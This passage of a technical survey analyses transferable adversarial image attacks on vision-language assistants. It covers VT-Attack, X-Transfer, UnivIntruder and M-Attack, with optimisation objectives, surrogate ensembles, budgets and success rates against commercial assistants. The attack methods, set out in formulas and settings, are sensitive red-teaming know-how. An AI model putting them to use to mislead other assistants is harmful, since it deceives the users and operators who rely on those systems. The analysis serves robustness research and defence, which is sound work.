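After this correction, the four mismatched victims average 12.1 points, or 42% of LLaVA's 28.4. The corresponding shares are 54% for the Grounding-Driven Attack, 33% for Attack-Bard, 28% for the caption-distance attack and 25% for TGR. These shares may be slightly too low, because PNA with PatchOut lowered the caption match a little on the mismatched assistants and may have caused some of the successes that the correction removes. Even so, "two thirds" looks like an upper estimate for VT-Attack on captions, and encoder reuse seems to account for nearer half of the real effect on LLaVA.

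The judge also adds some uncertainty. On 100 examples, pairs of the four judge models tested agreed 84% to 98% of the time, and all four agreed on 82 examples. Zhang and colleagues note that this measures agreement among models, not agreement with human judgments. They also chose judges with a different architecture from the victim's. If that meant using different judges for different victims, a stricter judge could account for a few points of difference between two assistants.

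LLaVA-1.5 is also two years older than Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL. If newer assistants can write passable captions from features that would mislead an older one, the comparison overstates the effect of encoder reuse.

JPEG compression also reduces the advantage of attacking a model that shares the attacker's encoder. After compression, the Grounding-Driven Attack succeeded on 34.2% of images with LLaVA, which shares the encoder, and on an average of 27.2% with Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, which don't. The difference fell from 15.3 points to 7.0.

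### Two tasks with a baseline

Zhang and colleagues did report results on unaltered images for two other tasks. One was classifying 32-pixel-wide images into ten categories. If the figures are read as plain error rates, VT-Attack raised LLaVA's rate by 57.0 points, from 7.2% to 64.2%. Among the models whose encoders differ from the attacker's, it raised the rate by 37.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL, 39.6 for Kimi-VL, 44.6 for InternVL3 and 54.4 for BLIP-2. The average rise for these four models was 44.0 points, or 77% of the rise for LLaVA.

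When the encoders differ, the attacks keep much more of their success on this task than on captions. Attack-Bard even did more harm to the mismatched assistants than to LLaVA, with an average rise of 32.0 points compared with 22.4. The tiny pictures may explain part of this. They contain little detail even after being enlarged, so a modest disturbance could be enough to make an assistant choose the wrong category. Random noise might have some of the same effect, but there is no figure for it.

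The other task was the text-reading test TextVQA, where the results point to a problem with the test itself. Kimi-VL's error rate rose from 8.0% on clean pictures to between 51.0% and 56.2% under all eight attacks, including those that barely changed captions. Qwen2.5-VL went from 19.4% to between 52.8% and 58.4%, and LLaVA, the matched victim, went from 51.2% to between 58.8% and 64.2%. These increases hardly varied with the strength of the attack, so they probably have another cause, possibly image size. If the attack software reduced each picture to the surrogate's input size, small print would become unreadable. The loss would be greatest for Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL, which normally process pictures at their original resolution. A simple comparison on this task could therefore mistake damage from resizing for general transfer.

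### The same victim under four surrogates

To avoid comparing different assistants, Zhang and colleagues also used four surrogates to attack only LLaVA on captioning, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Surrogate | Relation to LLaVA's encoder | Caption-distance attack | Attack-Bard | VT-Attack | Grounding-Driven Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | same weights, before fine-tuning | 41.8 | 38.4 | 46.0 | 55.4 |
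| CLIP ViT-B/16 | separate, same training method | 28.4 | 21.0 | 28.4 | 36.6 |
| SigLIP | separate, similar training method | 19.8 | 24.6 | 28.4 | 34.2 |
| DINOv2-B | separate, trained without captions | 16.0 | 16.4 | 19.2 | 19.6 |

With VT-Attack, adversarial images made on SigLIP were 62% as successful as those made on CLIP ViT-L/14, close to the two thirds found by comparing victims. After subtracting the same 17.6% as before, the figure is 38%, close to the 42% from that method. The two designs have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes a large error in either less likely.

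The CLIP ViT-B/16 entries for the caption-distance attack and VT-Attack are identical, as are all six accompanying caption-match scores. Two different attacks are unlikely to agree to four decimal places, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

Attacks that used DINOv2 had about the same success rates as an attack with no effect. However, DINOv2 has no text encoder, which several of these attacks need, so part of the failure could come from attacks that do not suit it.

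### Images made on the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL

All the images so far came from public encoders that many builders use. In their VEAttack study, Mei and colleagues also computed images on the encoders of two assistants, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, and showed them to other assistants. They used a budget of 16/255, twice that of Zhang and colleagues, and measured CIDEr on 1,000 COCO pictures. The clean scores in the last column come from their main tests, which used the full set of pictures.

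| Images made on the encoder of | Shown to | Under VEAttack | Under VT-Attack | Clean, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | mPLUG-Owl2 | 9.1 | 30.1 | 132.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL | 131.8 | 132.1 | 138.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | LLaVA-1.5 | 114.5 | 119.6 | 115.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | OpenFlamingo | 84.5 | 91.6 | 79.7 |
| Qwen-VL | Qwen-VL | 19.3 | 55.3 | 138.5 |
| Qwen-VL | mPLUG-Owl2 | 128.3 | 130.8 | 132.3 |
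| Qwen-VL | LLaVA-1.5 | 119.4 | 121.5 | 115.5 |
| Qwen-VL | OpenFlamingo | 86.0 | 96.3 | 79.7 |

The images severely degraded captions on the assistant that supplied the encoder and had little effect on the others. Several scores under attack are higher than the clean scores, probably because the 1,000 pictures were easier than the full set. OpenFlamingo scored 96.3 on these pictures under one attack, so its clean score on them was presumably at least that high. VEAttack images from mPLUG-Owl2 would then have lowered its score by 12% or more. The same reasoning gives a loss of about 6% for LLaVA. Both losses are far smaller than mPLUG-Owl2's own loss of 93%.

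Mei and colleagues suggest that large encoders develop features specialised for their own assistant and training data, so that an alteration tuned to one encoder has no meaning for another. They also suggest that smaller models cannot process disturbances from such high-dimensional features. As support, they plotted 100 patch vectors from each of three encoders and found three separate clusters.

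The plot is weak evidence because each encoder numbers its features in its own arbitrary way, so two encoders that respond identically to every alteration could still form separate clusters. The second suggestion is also hard to follow, since the victim receives an ordinary picture, not the surrogate's features.

Image size could partly explain why the attack images failed to transfer. mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL both take images of 448 by 448 pixels. Shrinking an image to the 336 by 336 pixels of LLaVA-1.5 or the 224 by 224 of OpenFlamingo averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels some of the attacker's fine changes. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the images also failed to transfer between mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, where no shrinking is needed.

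mPLUG-Owl2 poses a further problem for any simple account of encoder reuse. Wang and colleagues list its encoder as a further-trained ViT-L. If that training started from OpenAI's CLIP, then mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA count as matched, and yet images barely transferred between them in either direction. Ordinary further training, with no aim of resisting attacks, would then be enough to remove most of the danger.

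### Why CLIP looks like the better starting point

Researchers who attack unknown assistants nearly always start from CLIP-like encoders, and Mei and colleagues see their result as a reason for this. Their figures for CLIP only partly support that view. They tested adversarial images made with CLIP ViT-L/14 and its two hardened versions, TeCoA and FARE, on assistants with other encoders, again at 16/255. The percentages are losses from the clean score.

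| Images made on | MiniGPT-4 (clean 96.7) | mPLUG-Owl2 (clean 132.3) | Qwen-VL (clean 138.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.2 (43%) | 124.9 (6%) | 131.2 (5%) |
| TeCoA | 11.0 (89%) | 96.4 (27%) | 102.7 (26%) |
| FARE | 8.9 (91%) | 88.0 (33%) | 101.4 (27%) |

Images made on plain CLIP transferred to mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL no better than images made on those assistants' encoders transferred to LLaVA. The images that did transfer to these two assistants were made on hardened versions of CLIP. To see why, Mei and colleagues compared the features during the attack. An attack on FARE, a hardened version, had to push the features much further from their clean values than an attack on CLIP did. The resulting images also badly distorted CLIP's features, while images made on CLIP hardly moved FARE's. This supports the idea that an attack on a hardened encoder has to change what the picture appears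 to show, which affects other encoders too.

Malik and colleagues' transfer grid had the same one-way pattern between CLIP and FARE, a hardened copy of CLIP. This complicates a defender's choice of encoder. Installing FARE protects an assistant, but because FARE is public, an attacker can use it to reach assistants that contain neither FARE nor CLIP. An assistant with a different encoder may look safe when tested with attack images made on ordinary CLIP, yet lose a quarter to a third of its captioning score to images made on FARE.

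MiniGPT-4 is the exception, since it lost 43% even to plain CLIP images. Its encoder comes from the EVA family, which was trained partly to reproduce the features of OpenAI's CLIP, so the two encoders may share weaknesses even though their weights differ. However, Zhang and colleagues found that BLIP-2, which also uses EVA-CLIP, was no easier to fool with CLIP images than Qwen2.5-VL. They used half the budget and a different measure, so the two findings may be compatible, but MiniGPT-4 could also just be fragile.

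### Mismatched surrogates in 2024

*As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, found much stronger transfer from plain CLIP. It tested whether images made using public CLIP encoders could degrade the outputs of more than 20 models built on CLIP. The tasks were captioning, question answering, object detection and segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image with a category.

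The Patch Representation Misalignment attack lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and altered vectors of every patch in every layer of the surrogate. The search ran for 250 steps at 8/255 and resized the picture at random. The two surrogates were CLIP ViT-B/16 and a CLIP model built on ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network that processes a picture through small sliding filters instead of a transformer's attention.

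None of the captioning victims shared a backbone with either surrogate. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO, with losses in brackets.

| Victim | Its encoder | Clean | Images from ViT-B/16 | Images from ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapDec | CLIP ResNet-50×4 (convolutional) | 92.4 | 40.6 (56%) | 29.7 (68%) |
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.3 | 45.3 (48%) | 63.5 (27%) |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 106.9 | 57.0 (47%) | 84.7 (21%) |

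Question answering was less affected. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 54.1% to 37.6% with images from ViT-B/16 and to 50.2% with images from ConvNeXt-L. OpenFlamingo's fell from 31.9% to 20.8% and 26.6%, respectively. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models rely on the wording of the question and depend less on the picture.

Attacks worked better between encoders of similar design, even though none of these encoders share weights. Images made with the convolutional surrogate did the most harm to the convolutional victim, and images made with the transformer surrogate did the most harm to the two transformer victims.

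These scores allow another estimate that does not depend on a judge. When Mei and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5's own encoder at 8/255, the model's COCO score fell by 95%. Compared with that matched attack, images from ViT-B/16 did about half as much damage, and images from ConvNeXt-L about a fifth. The estimate is rough because the two studies used different attacks and test pictures.

### Effort and resizing

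Random resizing accounts for much of the damage to mismatched victims. Hu and colleagues tested this on segmentation with the ConvNeXt-L surrogate. CAT-Seg, a segmentation model built on CLIP ViT-L, scored 50.4 on clean pictures, 47.7 (5% lower) under the attack without resizing, and 32.1 (36% lower) with it. FC-CLIP, a segmentation model with the same type of encoder as the surrogate, fell from 63.2 to less than 1 with or without resizing.

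Only attackers who lack the victim's encoder need techniques of this kind. This may be one reason Hu and colleagues saw substantial transfer from plain CLIP and Mei and colleagues did not. It also means that encoder reuse looks more important when tested with a simple attack than with an elaborate one.

Attacking every layer had a similar benefit. CAT-Seg on ViT-L fell from 50.4 points to 35.0 when Hu and colleagues disturbed only the last layer of ViT-B/16, and to 22.4 when they disturbed all layers.

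### When the mismatched surrogate did more damage

Hu and colleagues report that attack images sometimes worked better when made with an encoder that differed from the target's. The segmentation models ZSSeg and ZegFormer both use CLIP ViT-B. Images made with the matching ViT-B/16 reduced ZSSeg's score from 46.9 to 8.3, and images made with ConvNeXt-L reduced it to 6.3. ZegFormer's score fell from 41.3 to 9.1 and 7.6 respectively. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that encoders of different designs rely on many of the same non-robust features, patterns that help a model recognise things but that a slight alteration can destroy. They think the likely cause is that the encoders were all trained on images and captions.

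The margins are small, and other models built on ViT-B show the opposite. SAN fell from 54.1 to 6.1 with images from ViT-B/16 but only to 30.8 with images from ConvNeXt-L, and CAT-Seg on ViT-B fell from 57.4 to 6.6 and 25.2, respectively. Unlike these models, ZSSeg and ZegFormer run a separate convolutional network to propose regions before CLIP labels them, and images from a convolutional surrogate may have disrupted that network too. If so, the convolutional surrogate was more similar to part of the victim than the ViT-B/16 surrogate was, and the result is weak evidence about whether sharing an encoder matters.

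### The role of training on captions

To test how the surrogate's training affects the attack, Hu and colleagues replaced the CLIP-trained ViT-B with a network of the same architecture trained to classify images. They tested the attack images made with each network on six segmentation models that use other encoders. Images made with the CLIP-trained network lowered these models' scores by 59% on average, and images made with the classifier lowered them by 29%.

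Transfer between unrelated encoders thus depends on how similar their training was, and DINOv2's poor result in Zhang and colleagues' test fits this pattern. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 also use encoders trained partly by matching images with text. These encoders share no weights with CLIP, but they are more similar to it than "mismatched" suggests. The rates at which CLIP images fooled these assistants may therefore not hold for an assistant whose encoder never learned from captions.

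## Images made on one public encoder and on many at once

Hu and colleagues computed each image on a single surrogate. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's encoder can also optimise one change against several encoders at the same time, which researchers call a surrogate ensemble. With T surrogates f₁ to f_T and a loss ℓ that is low when the attack succeeds, the attacker solves

minimise (1/T) Σᵢ ℓ( fᵢ(I + δ) ) subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel value

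A change that exploits a quirk of one encoder lowers only one of the T terms, so the search makes more progress with changes that disturb most of the encoders. A weakness that many encoders share is also more likely to exist in the victim.

### What each extra surrogate adds

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, compare this to ordinary machine learning, with the surrogates as training examples and the victim as the test. They optimised targeted images on between 1 and 64 image classifiers, with a budget of 8/255, and showed them to other classifiers. The attack success rate followed

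success rate = α log T + C

where α and C depend on the victim and the target. Each doubling of the ensemble adds about the same number of points, so the step from 32 surrogates to 64 helps about as much as the step from one to two. The formula can only hold over a limited range, since a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

Large ensembles also make the search harder. Each surrogate pushes the pixels in a different direction, and with many surrogates these directions largely cancel. With a standard optimiser the average shrank toward zero, so Liu, Chen and colleagues used an optimiser that favours changes on which the surrogates agree.

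The images were then tested on three assistants: LLaVA-1.5, DeepSeek-VL and Phi-3-vision. The success rate was very low when the images were made on few surrogate models, and it rose with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, at a different rate for each assistant. Encoder reuse probably doesn't explain this rise, since the surrogates were ImageNet classifiers. Images made on ensembles of CLIP encoders have since reached high success rates on commercial systems too.

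### X-Transfer: one change for every picture

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, used a much larger range of image-text encoders and set themselves a harder task. Their attack produces a universal adversarial perturbation, a single δ that the attacker adds to any picture without further computation. The untargeted version minimises the average, over many pictures and several encoders, of

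cos( fᵢ(I + δ), fᵢ(I) )

which is the similarity between the summary vectors of the altered and the clean picture.

The encoders come from a pool of 16, 32 or 64 public models. Running all of them at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer picks k of them each time: 4, 8 or 16, depending on the pool. It chooses those with the highest value of

Rᵢ + √( 2 ln n / nᵢ )

Rᵢ is a running average of the loss on encoder i, which stays high as long as δ fails to fool that encoder. The second term is large for encoders the search has rarely picked, where nᵢ is the number of times it has picked encoder i and n is the total number of picks. The search therefore concentrates on the encoders that are hardest to fool but keeps returning to the others. In the pool of 16, picking one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8.

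The selection rule adds little. With the pool of 16 encoders, the average success rate on image classification was 69.2% with the rule and 66.9% with random selection, compared with 48.4% for a single fixed surrogate. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having a varied pool.

Huang and colleagues tested the attack on nine CLIP-type encoders that they had kept out of the pools, with a perturbation budget of 12/255. The average success rate on classification rose from 69.2% with 16 encoders in the pool to 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64. Success rate here means the share of the clean score that the victim loses, the same measure as Mei and colleagues' score reduction rate.

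### Results on four assistants

The same δ was also tested on four assistants. The table shows the share of its COCO captioning score that each assistant lost. The last column shows the share of accuracy each lost on OK-VQA, a test whose questions require outside knowledge.

| Assistant | Encoder | One surrogate | Pool of 16 | Pool of 32 | Pool of 64 | OK-VQA, pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
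| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 34.1% | 39.6% | 47.1% | 53.3% | 28.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 9.4% | 21.0% | 24.2% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| MiniGPT4-v2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | 12.3% | 23.2% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 17.6% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | 18.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 64.1% | 53.7% |

Captioning losses were still growing at 64 encoders. But on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, all four assistants lost slightly less with 64 encoders than with 32, so a larger pool does not help the attack on every task.

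A universal perturbation, which is the same for every image, is weaker than one fitted to each image. Hu and colleagues' individually fitted perturbations, made on a single CLIP ViT-B/16 with a smaller limit of 8/255, lowered LLaVA's COCO score by 47%. X-Transfer's universal perturbation, made with 64 encoders, lowered it by 29.6%.

The wrong answers were more alike than those Wang and colleagues saw under VT-Attack. In one example, LLaVA, MiniGPT4-v2 and BLIP-2 all described an altered landscape as the cover of a book, although LLaVA uses a different encoder from the other two. People see δ as faint buildings mixed with nonsense lettering, which may explain the book-cover answers. Huang and colleagues picked the example, so it shows only that assistants with different encoders can make the same mistake.

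X-Transfer also has a targeted version. When the target was "A great white shark flying over a bridge", LLaVA described a shark flying over a city. Huang and colleagues tested ten target texts and scored the answers with BLEU-4, which counts word sequences shared with the target. With the pool of 64, the COCO scores ranged from 11.3 for MiniGPT4-v2 to 17.8 for OpenFlamingo, on a scale where 100 is an exact match. These scores suggest that the answers often resembled the target but seldom matched it word for word. They can't be converted into a share of successful images.

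### Were the victims' encoders in the pool?

Huang and colleagues state that the pools contain none of the victims' encoders, and their published lists support this. OpenAI trained the encoders of OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, but it trained none of the models in the 64 entries. The lists also don't include EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14, the encoder of MiniGPT4-v2 and BLIP-2.

The largest pool contains EVA01-g-14-plus, a close relative of the victims' encoder. According to *EVA* (2022), which Huang and colleagues cite for the victims' encoder, training of that encoder's image network started from the weights of EVA, an earlier vision model. In *EVA-CLIP* (2023), Sun, Fang and colleagues started the "plus" version from the same weights and trained it on a larger collection of captioned images. Neither encoder derives from the other, but they share starting weights, so the pair falls between encoder reuse and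 general transfer.

The related encoder is in the pool of 64 but not in the smaller ones, so comparing the results for 32 and 64 encoders gives a rough test of its effect. If the shared starting weights mattered a great deal, the attack should have improved more against the two assistants with the EVA encoder than against the two with OpenAI's CLIP.

| Victims | Relative in the pool of 64 | Average COCO loss, pool of 32 | Average COCO loss, pool of 64 | Rise |
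|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, LLaVA | none that shares weights | 35.7% | 41.5% | 5.8 points |
| MiniGPT4-v2, BLIP-2 | EVA01-g-14-plus | 38.8% | 46.4% | 7.6 points |

The difference is less than two points, and the EVA average combines two very different results. BLIP-2's loss rose by 11.2 points, the most of the four models, while MiniGPT4-v2's rose by 4.0, the least, although both use the same encoder. Under the targeted version, BLIP-2's loss fell slightly, from 53.0% to 52.2%. The related encoder does not seem to have contributed much, but the test is weak because the larger pool also added 31 other encoders, and its search used only 16 of the 64 at each step.

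The two OpenAI victims provide cleaner evidence of general transfer, because their losses of 53.3% and 29.6% come from images made on encoders that share no weights with theirs. The rates also differ more between assistants with the same encoder than between the two groups, so the connector, the language model or the handling of image size matters a good deal. For example, Huang and colleagues stretched δ from 224 pixels to each assistant's input size, which is largest for MiniGPT4-v2, at 448.

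### Why a large pool blurs the comparison

A researcher who uses 64 surrogates instead of one has to check 64 relationships for each victim, not all of which are clear from the encoders' names. Among the nine encoders that Huang and colleagues used as victims, EVA02-E/14 has a "plus" version in the largest pool. The SigLIP, CLIPA and MetaCLIP victims also have pool members trained by the same method on the same data, though in other sizes. The high average for the nine encoders therefore includes some victims that are more closely related to the pool than others.

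Overlap in training data is even harder to exclude. Of the 64 encoders, 28 were trained on versions of LAION, and three more on Merged-2B, which Sun and colleagues assembled mostly from LAION. They also list LAION-400M as the training data of the EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14, and seven encoders in the largest pool were trained on it too. Huang and colleagues found that training data affects the attack. When they ran X-Transfer on four CLIP encoders fine-tuned on satellite photographs, δ looked like satellite imagery, even when the search used ordinary ImageNet pictures.

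The pool is also less varied than the number 64 suggests. It includes three pairs of encoders saved one training pass apart and three versions of one large ConvNeXt model. These near-copies may be one reason the gains on classification shrank as the pool grew.

Researchers could separate the two effects by running the attack twice with the same victim, pictures and search, once with every encoder related to the victim's in the pool and once with all of them removed. The drop in success would measure how much the related encoders contribute. Huang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

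Retraining can protect an encoder even from an attack built on a large pool of encoders. Huang and colleagues tested δ on FARE and TeCoA, the two versions of CLIP retrained to resist changes of only 2/255. On average, FARE lost 13.4% of its classification accuracy and TeCoA lost 6.6%, while the ordinary encoders lost at least 69%. Both still lost more than 95% to visible patches, which cover part of the picture and can change its pixels by any amount.

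### UnivIntruder: a single small CLIP model

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents UnivIntruder, an attack that also produces one δ for all pictures, but from a single public surrogate, a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B. The attack is targeted, so the attacker names an object the victim should report, such as a hen, and lists other categories it should not report.

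UnivIntruder works with differences between features. For a target t and a picture whose category is c, it computes

s(t) = cos( f(I + δ) − f(I), g(t) − g(c) )

where f is CLIP's image encoder and g its text encoder. The first difference is the effect of δ on the picture's features. The second is the direction from the true category to the target in the text features. The search raises s(t) relative to the same quantity for all the other categories. Subtracting the clean picture removes whatever the training pictures happen to have in common, such as a blue tint, so δ does not adapt to it.

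At every step, UnivIntruder also rotates, shifts, rescales or mirrors the altered picture at random and blanks out three rectangles. These random changes improve the attack far more than the subtraction does. On four families of ImageNet classifiers, success ranged from 63% to 85% for the full method, from 45% to 71% without the subtraction, and from 0.4% to 12% without the random changes.

### How UnivIntruder reached 80%

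To test commercial assistants, Xu and colleagues added a δ for "hen" to 100 ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 16/255. They uploaded each picture by hand, asked the assistant to classify it concisely, and sorted the answers into five groups.

| The answer named | Counted as success | Claude-3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the hen | yes | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| the hen and the real object | yes | 28% | 30% | 38% |
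| both, with the hen described as an unnatural layer | no | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| some third object | no | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| only the real object | no | 16% | 20% | 18% |

The paper's headline figure of up to 80% is the sum of the first two rows for Claude-3.5, and the same sum is 64% for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-4o. Counting only answers that replaced the real object lowers the rates to 52%, 34% and 16%, respectively. With both rows counted, four earlier attacks scored between 1% and 11% on the same assistants.

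The first three rows add up to the share of pictures in which each assistant mentioned a hen at all, which was 80% for Claude-3.5, 74% for GPT-4 and 78% for GPT-4o. These rates are similar, and the assistants differed mainly in whether they described the hen as part of the scene. This suggests that δ contains something like a faint image of a hen, which the assistants recognised much as they would a watermark. In a separate test by Xu and colleagues, ten volunteers saw no change in 64.5% of pictures altered at 16/255.

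The success rates are hard to generalise. With 100 pictures, the margin of error from the choice of pictures alone is 8 to 10 points. All the assistant results use one target object, and a different one might transfer better or worse. Asking for a classification in a few words also gives an added object more weight than asking for a full description. Given these limits and the different budgets and measures, comparing the 80% with X-Transfer's 29.6% on LLaVA does not show that one surrogate works better than 64.

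### Reuse or general transfer in UnivIntruder

The makers of Claude and GPT have not disclosed their encoders, so the assistant results alone cannot rule out encoder reuse. But it would be surprising if assistants from both companies used this small ViT-B/32 or a fine-tuned version of it. Reuse is much more plausible when an attack on a closed assistant uses 64 public encoders, including some of the strongest available, because the assistant's builder may well have started from one of them.

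UnivIntruder's results on open classifiers support general transfer more directly. Xu and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers from seven families that do not run on CLIP, and on average the classifiers labeled 69.7% of the pictures as the target object. The budget was 32/255, twice that of the assistant test, and changes that large are often visible.

The choice of surrogate still mattered. With SigLIP in place of CLIP, the average fell to 51.5%, and on the Vision Transformer classifiers it fell from 63.4% to 14.7%. Neither surrogate is the victims' own encoder, so a gap this large can arise without encoder reuse.

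## Commercial systems whose encoders are not disclosed

UnivIntruder fooled GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 Sonnet, but Xu and colleagues could not know how closely either model's encoder was related to their surrogate. Every test on a commercial system has this problem. Researchers can't sort GPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok by whether their encoders match the surrogate, and one of them might, like Fuyu, have no separate vision encoder. The only evidence is the success rate and how it changes with different surrogates, perturbation budgets and images.

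### From Bard to AnyAttack

In 2023, Dong and colleagues attacked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Their attack, SSA-CWA, used several surrogates at once and favoured alterations that keep working when the picture or the surrogate changes slightly. According to Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, it succeeded on Bard 22% of the time, and Bard rejected 5% of the pictures. (The Li and Zhao of this team are not the lead authors of BLIP-2 and the 2023 transfer study.)

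AnyAttack (2024) trains a separate network to produce the alterations, first on a very large collection of unlabelled images and then on the kind of image under attack. Li and colleagues tested AnyAttack and SSA-CWA on 100 images, with alterations limited to 16/255, aiming for the content of a chosen target image. SSA-CWA succeeded on 9% of images with GPT-4o, 4% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AnyAttack reached 42%, 48% and 23%, but its alterations formed a conspicuous, template-like pattern. The image-image matching attack from the 2023 study, run on one CLIP model at a time, never exceeded 2%.

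### M-Attack: matching pieces of the picture

Li and colleagues first examined failed attacks. The alterations were spread almost evenly over the picture and contained no recognisable detail. In about a fifth of cases the assistant's response mentioned something odd, but only in vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

Their own attack, M-Attack, compares pieces of the two pictures instead of whole pictures. At every step it cuts a random region out of the altered picture, enlarges it to full size, does the same with the target picture Z, and makes the features of the two regions more similar:

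maximise averageᵢ cos( fᵢ(crop(I + δ)), fᵢ(crop(Z)) ) subject to |δ| ≤ 16/255 for every pixel value

The average covers three surrogates: CLIP ViT-B/16, CLIP ViT-B/32 and a larger CLIP model, ViT-g/14, trained on LAION-2B. The patches shift with every crop, so the search can't depend on one exact alignment between the alteration and a surrogate's grid. Details of the target build up near the middle of the picture because most crops include that area.

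Matching whole pictures produced the highest feature similarity on the surrogate models but the lowest success rate on the commercial assistants. Cropping the altered picture accounted for most of the improvement in success rate, and cropping the target added little.

M-Attack succeeded on 95% of the 100 pictures with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and on 94% with o1, a reasoning model. It succeeded on 78% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 29% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rates for the reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude were within three points of those for the ordinary versions. Li and colleagues suggest that the two versions of each model share similar vision components and that the extra reasoning happens only in text. They inferred this without inside knowledge of the components, but it agrees with evidence from open assistants that later stages rarely repair damaged features.

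### What "over 90%" counts

Li and colleagues judged each attack by having the victim model describe both the altered picture and the target picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. The rating instructions assign 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme but differ in content, and 0.5 or higher to descriptions of the same subject.

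A larger test on 1,000 pictures shows how much this rule matters. The table gives the share of pictures that pass at increasingly strict thresholds.

| Threshold | GPT-4o, M-Attack | GPT-4o, AnyAttack | Gemini 2.0, M-Attack | Claude 3.5, M-Attack | Claude 3.5, AnyAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 41.9% | 76.3% | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 8.2% | 44.4% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 1.8% | 28.4% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
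| 0.9 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

With ten times as many pictures, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 87%. It was 61% if the description had to be about the target's subject. GPT-4o remained the easiest of the three models to fool at every threshold, and Claude remained the hardest.

Li and colleagues also labelled each target picture with a few keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how many appeared in the victim model's description of the attacked image. M-Attack led GPT-4o to mention at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of the pictures, at least half for 54%, and all of them for 13%.

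Chance contributes little to these figures. The 2023 attack almost never worked on these assistants, so it serves as a rough control. It scored 0% to 2% by the similarity rule and 4% to 9% by the loosest keyword rule.

### M-Attack-V2 and the assistants of September 2026

The same laboratory later published a successor, M-Attack-V2, motivated by a flaw in the original. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the directions in which successive crops pushed the pixels and found them almost unrelated, even when the crops overlapped heavily. The patch grid is fixed, so a shift of a few pixels changes the content of every patch and how the patches interact.

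M-Attack-V2 therefore averages over several crops before each change to the picture. If the directions from single crops vary around their mean with variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between their deviations, the variance of an average over K crops is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as K grows, so averaging removes what is specific to one crop and keeps what the crops share. The attack also replaces the rough crops of the target with a few pictures similar to it, reuses directions from earlier steps, and runs on four CLIP models with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels.

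Zhao and colleagues tested six commercial assistants, several of them released in September 2026. The table gives the attack's success rates, in percent, on 100 pairs of pictures at a perturbation budget of 16/255. In the last column, the attack also used DINOv2 and the small open assistant InternVL3-1B as surrogates.

| Assistant | SSA-CWA | AnyAttack | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, two more surrogates |
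|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 28 | 40 | 60 | 73 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12 | 19 | 40 | 61 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 22 | 24 | 76 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17 | 31 | 85 | 97 | 99 |
| Grok 4.7 | 26 | 49 | 95 | 98 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 34 | 88 | 95 | 99 |

In a larger test of 1,000 pairs, which did not include Claude, M-Attack-V2 scored 53% on GPT-6 Astra, 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 61% on GPT-6 Luna, compared with 28%, 26% and 32% for M-Attack. The improvement on the GPT-6 models is therefore real, although the rates are lower than in the smaller test.

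OpenAI's models became harder to fool between generations. On GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, M-Attack succeeded 98% of the time and M-Attack-V2 100%, compared with 40% and 60% on GPT-6 Astra. The judge also changed, from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, but a stricter judge can't be the main cause of the drop, since GPT-6.1 Sol rated 95% of M-Attack's results on Grok 4.7 as successful. Something in how OpenAI processes images or how its models answer must have changed.

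M-Attack-V2 also succeeded against o3, a reasoning model that can zoom in on parts of a picture, on 98% of pictures. In some cases o3 detected strange artefacts and inspected the suspicious area, but still gave an answer close to the target.

### Two attacks with other aims

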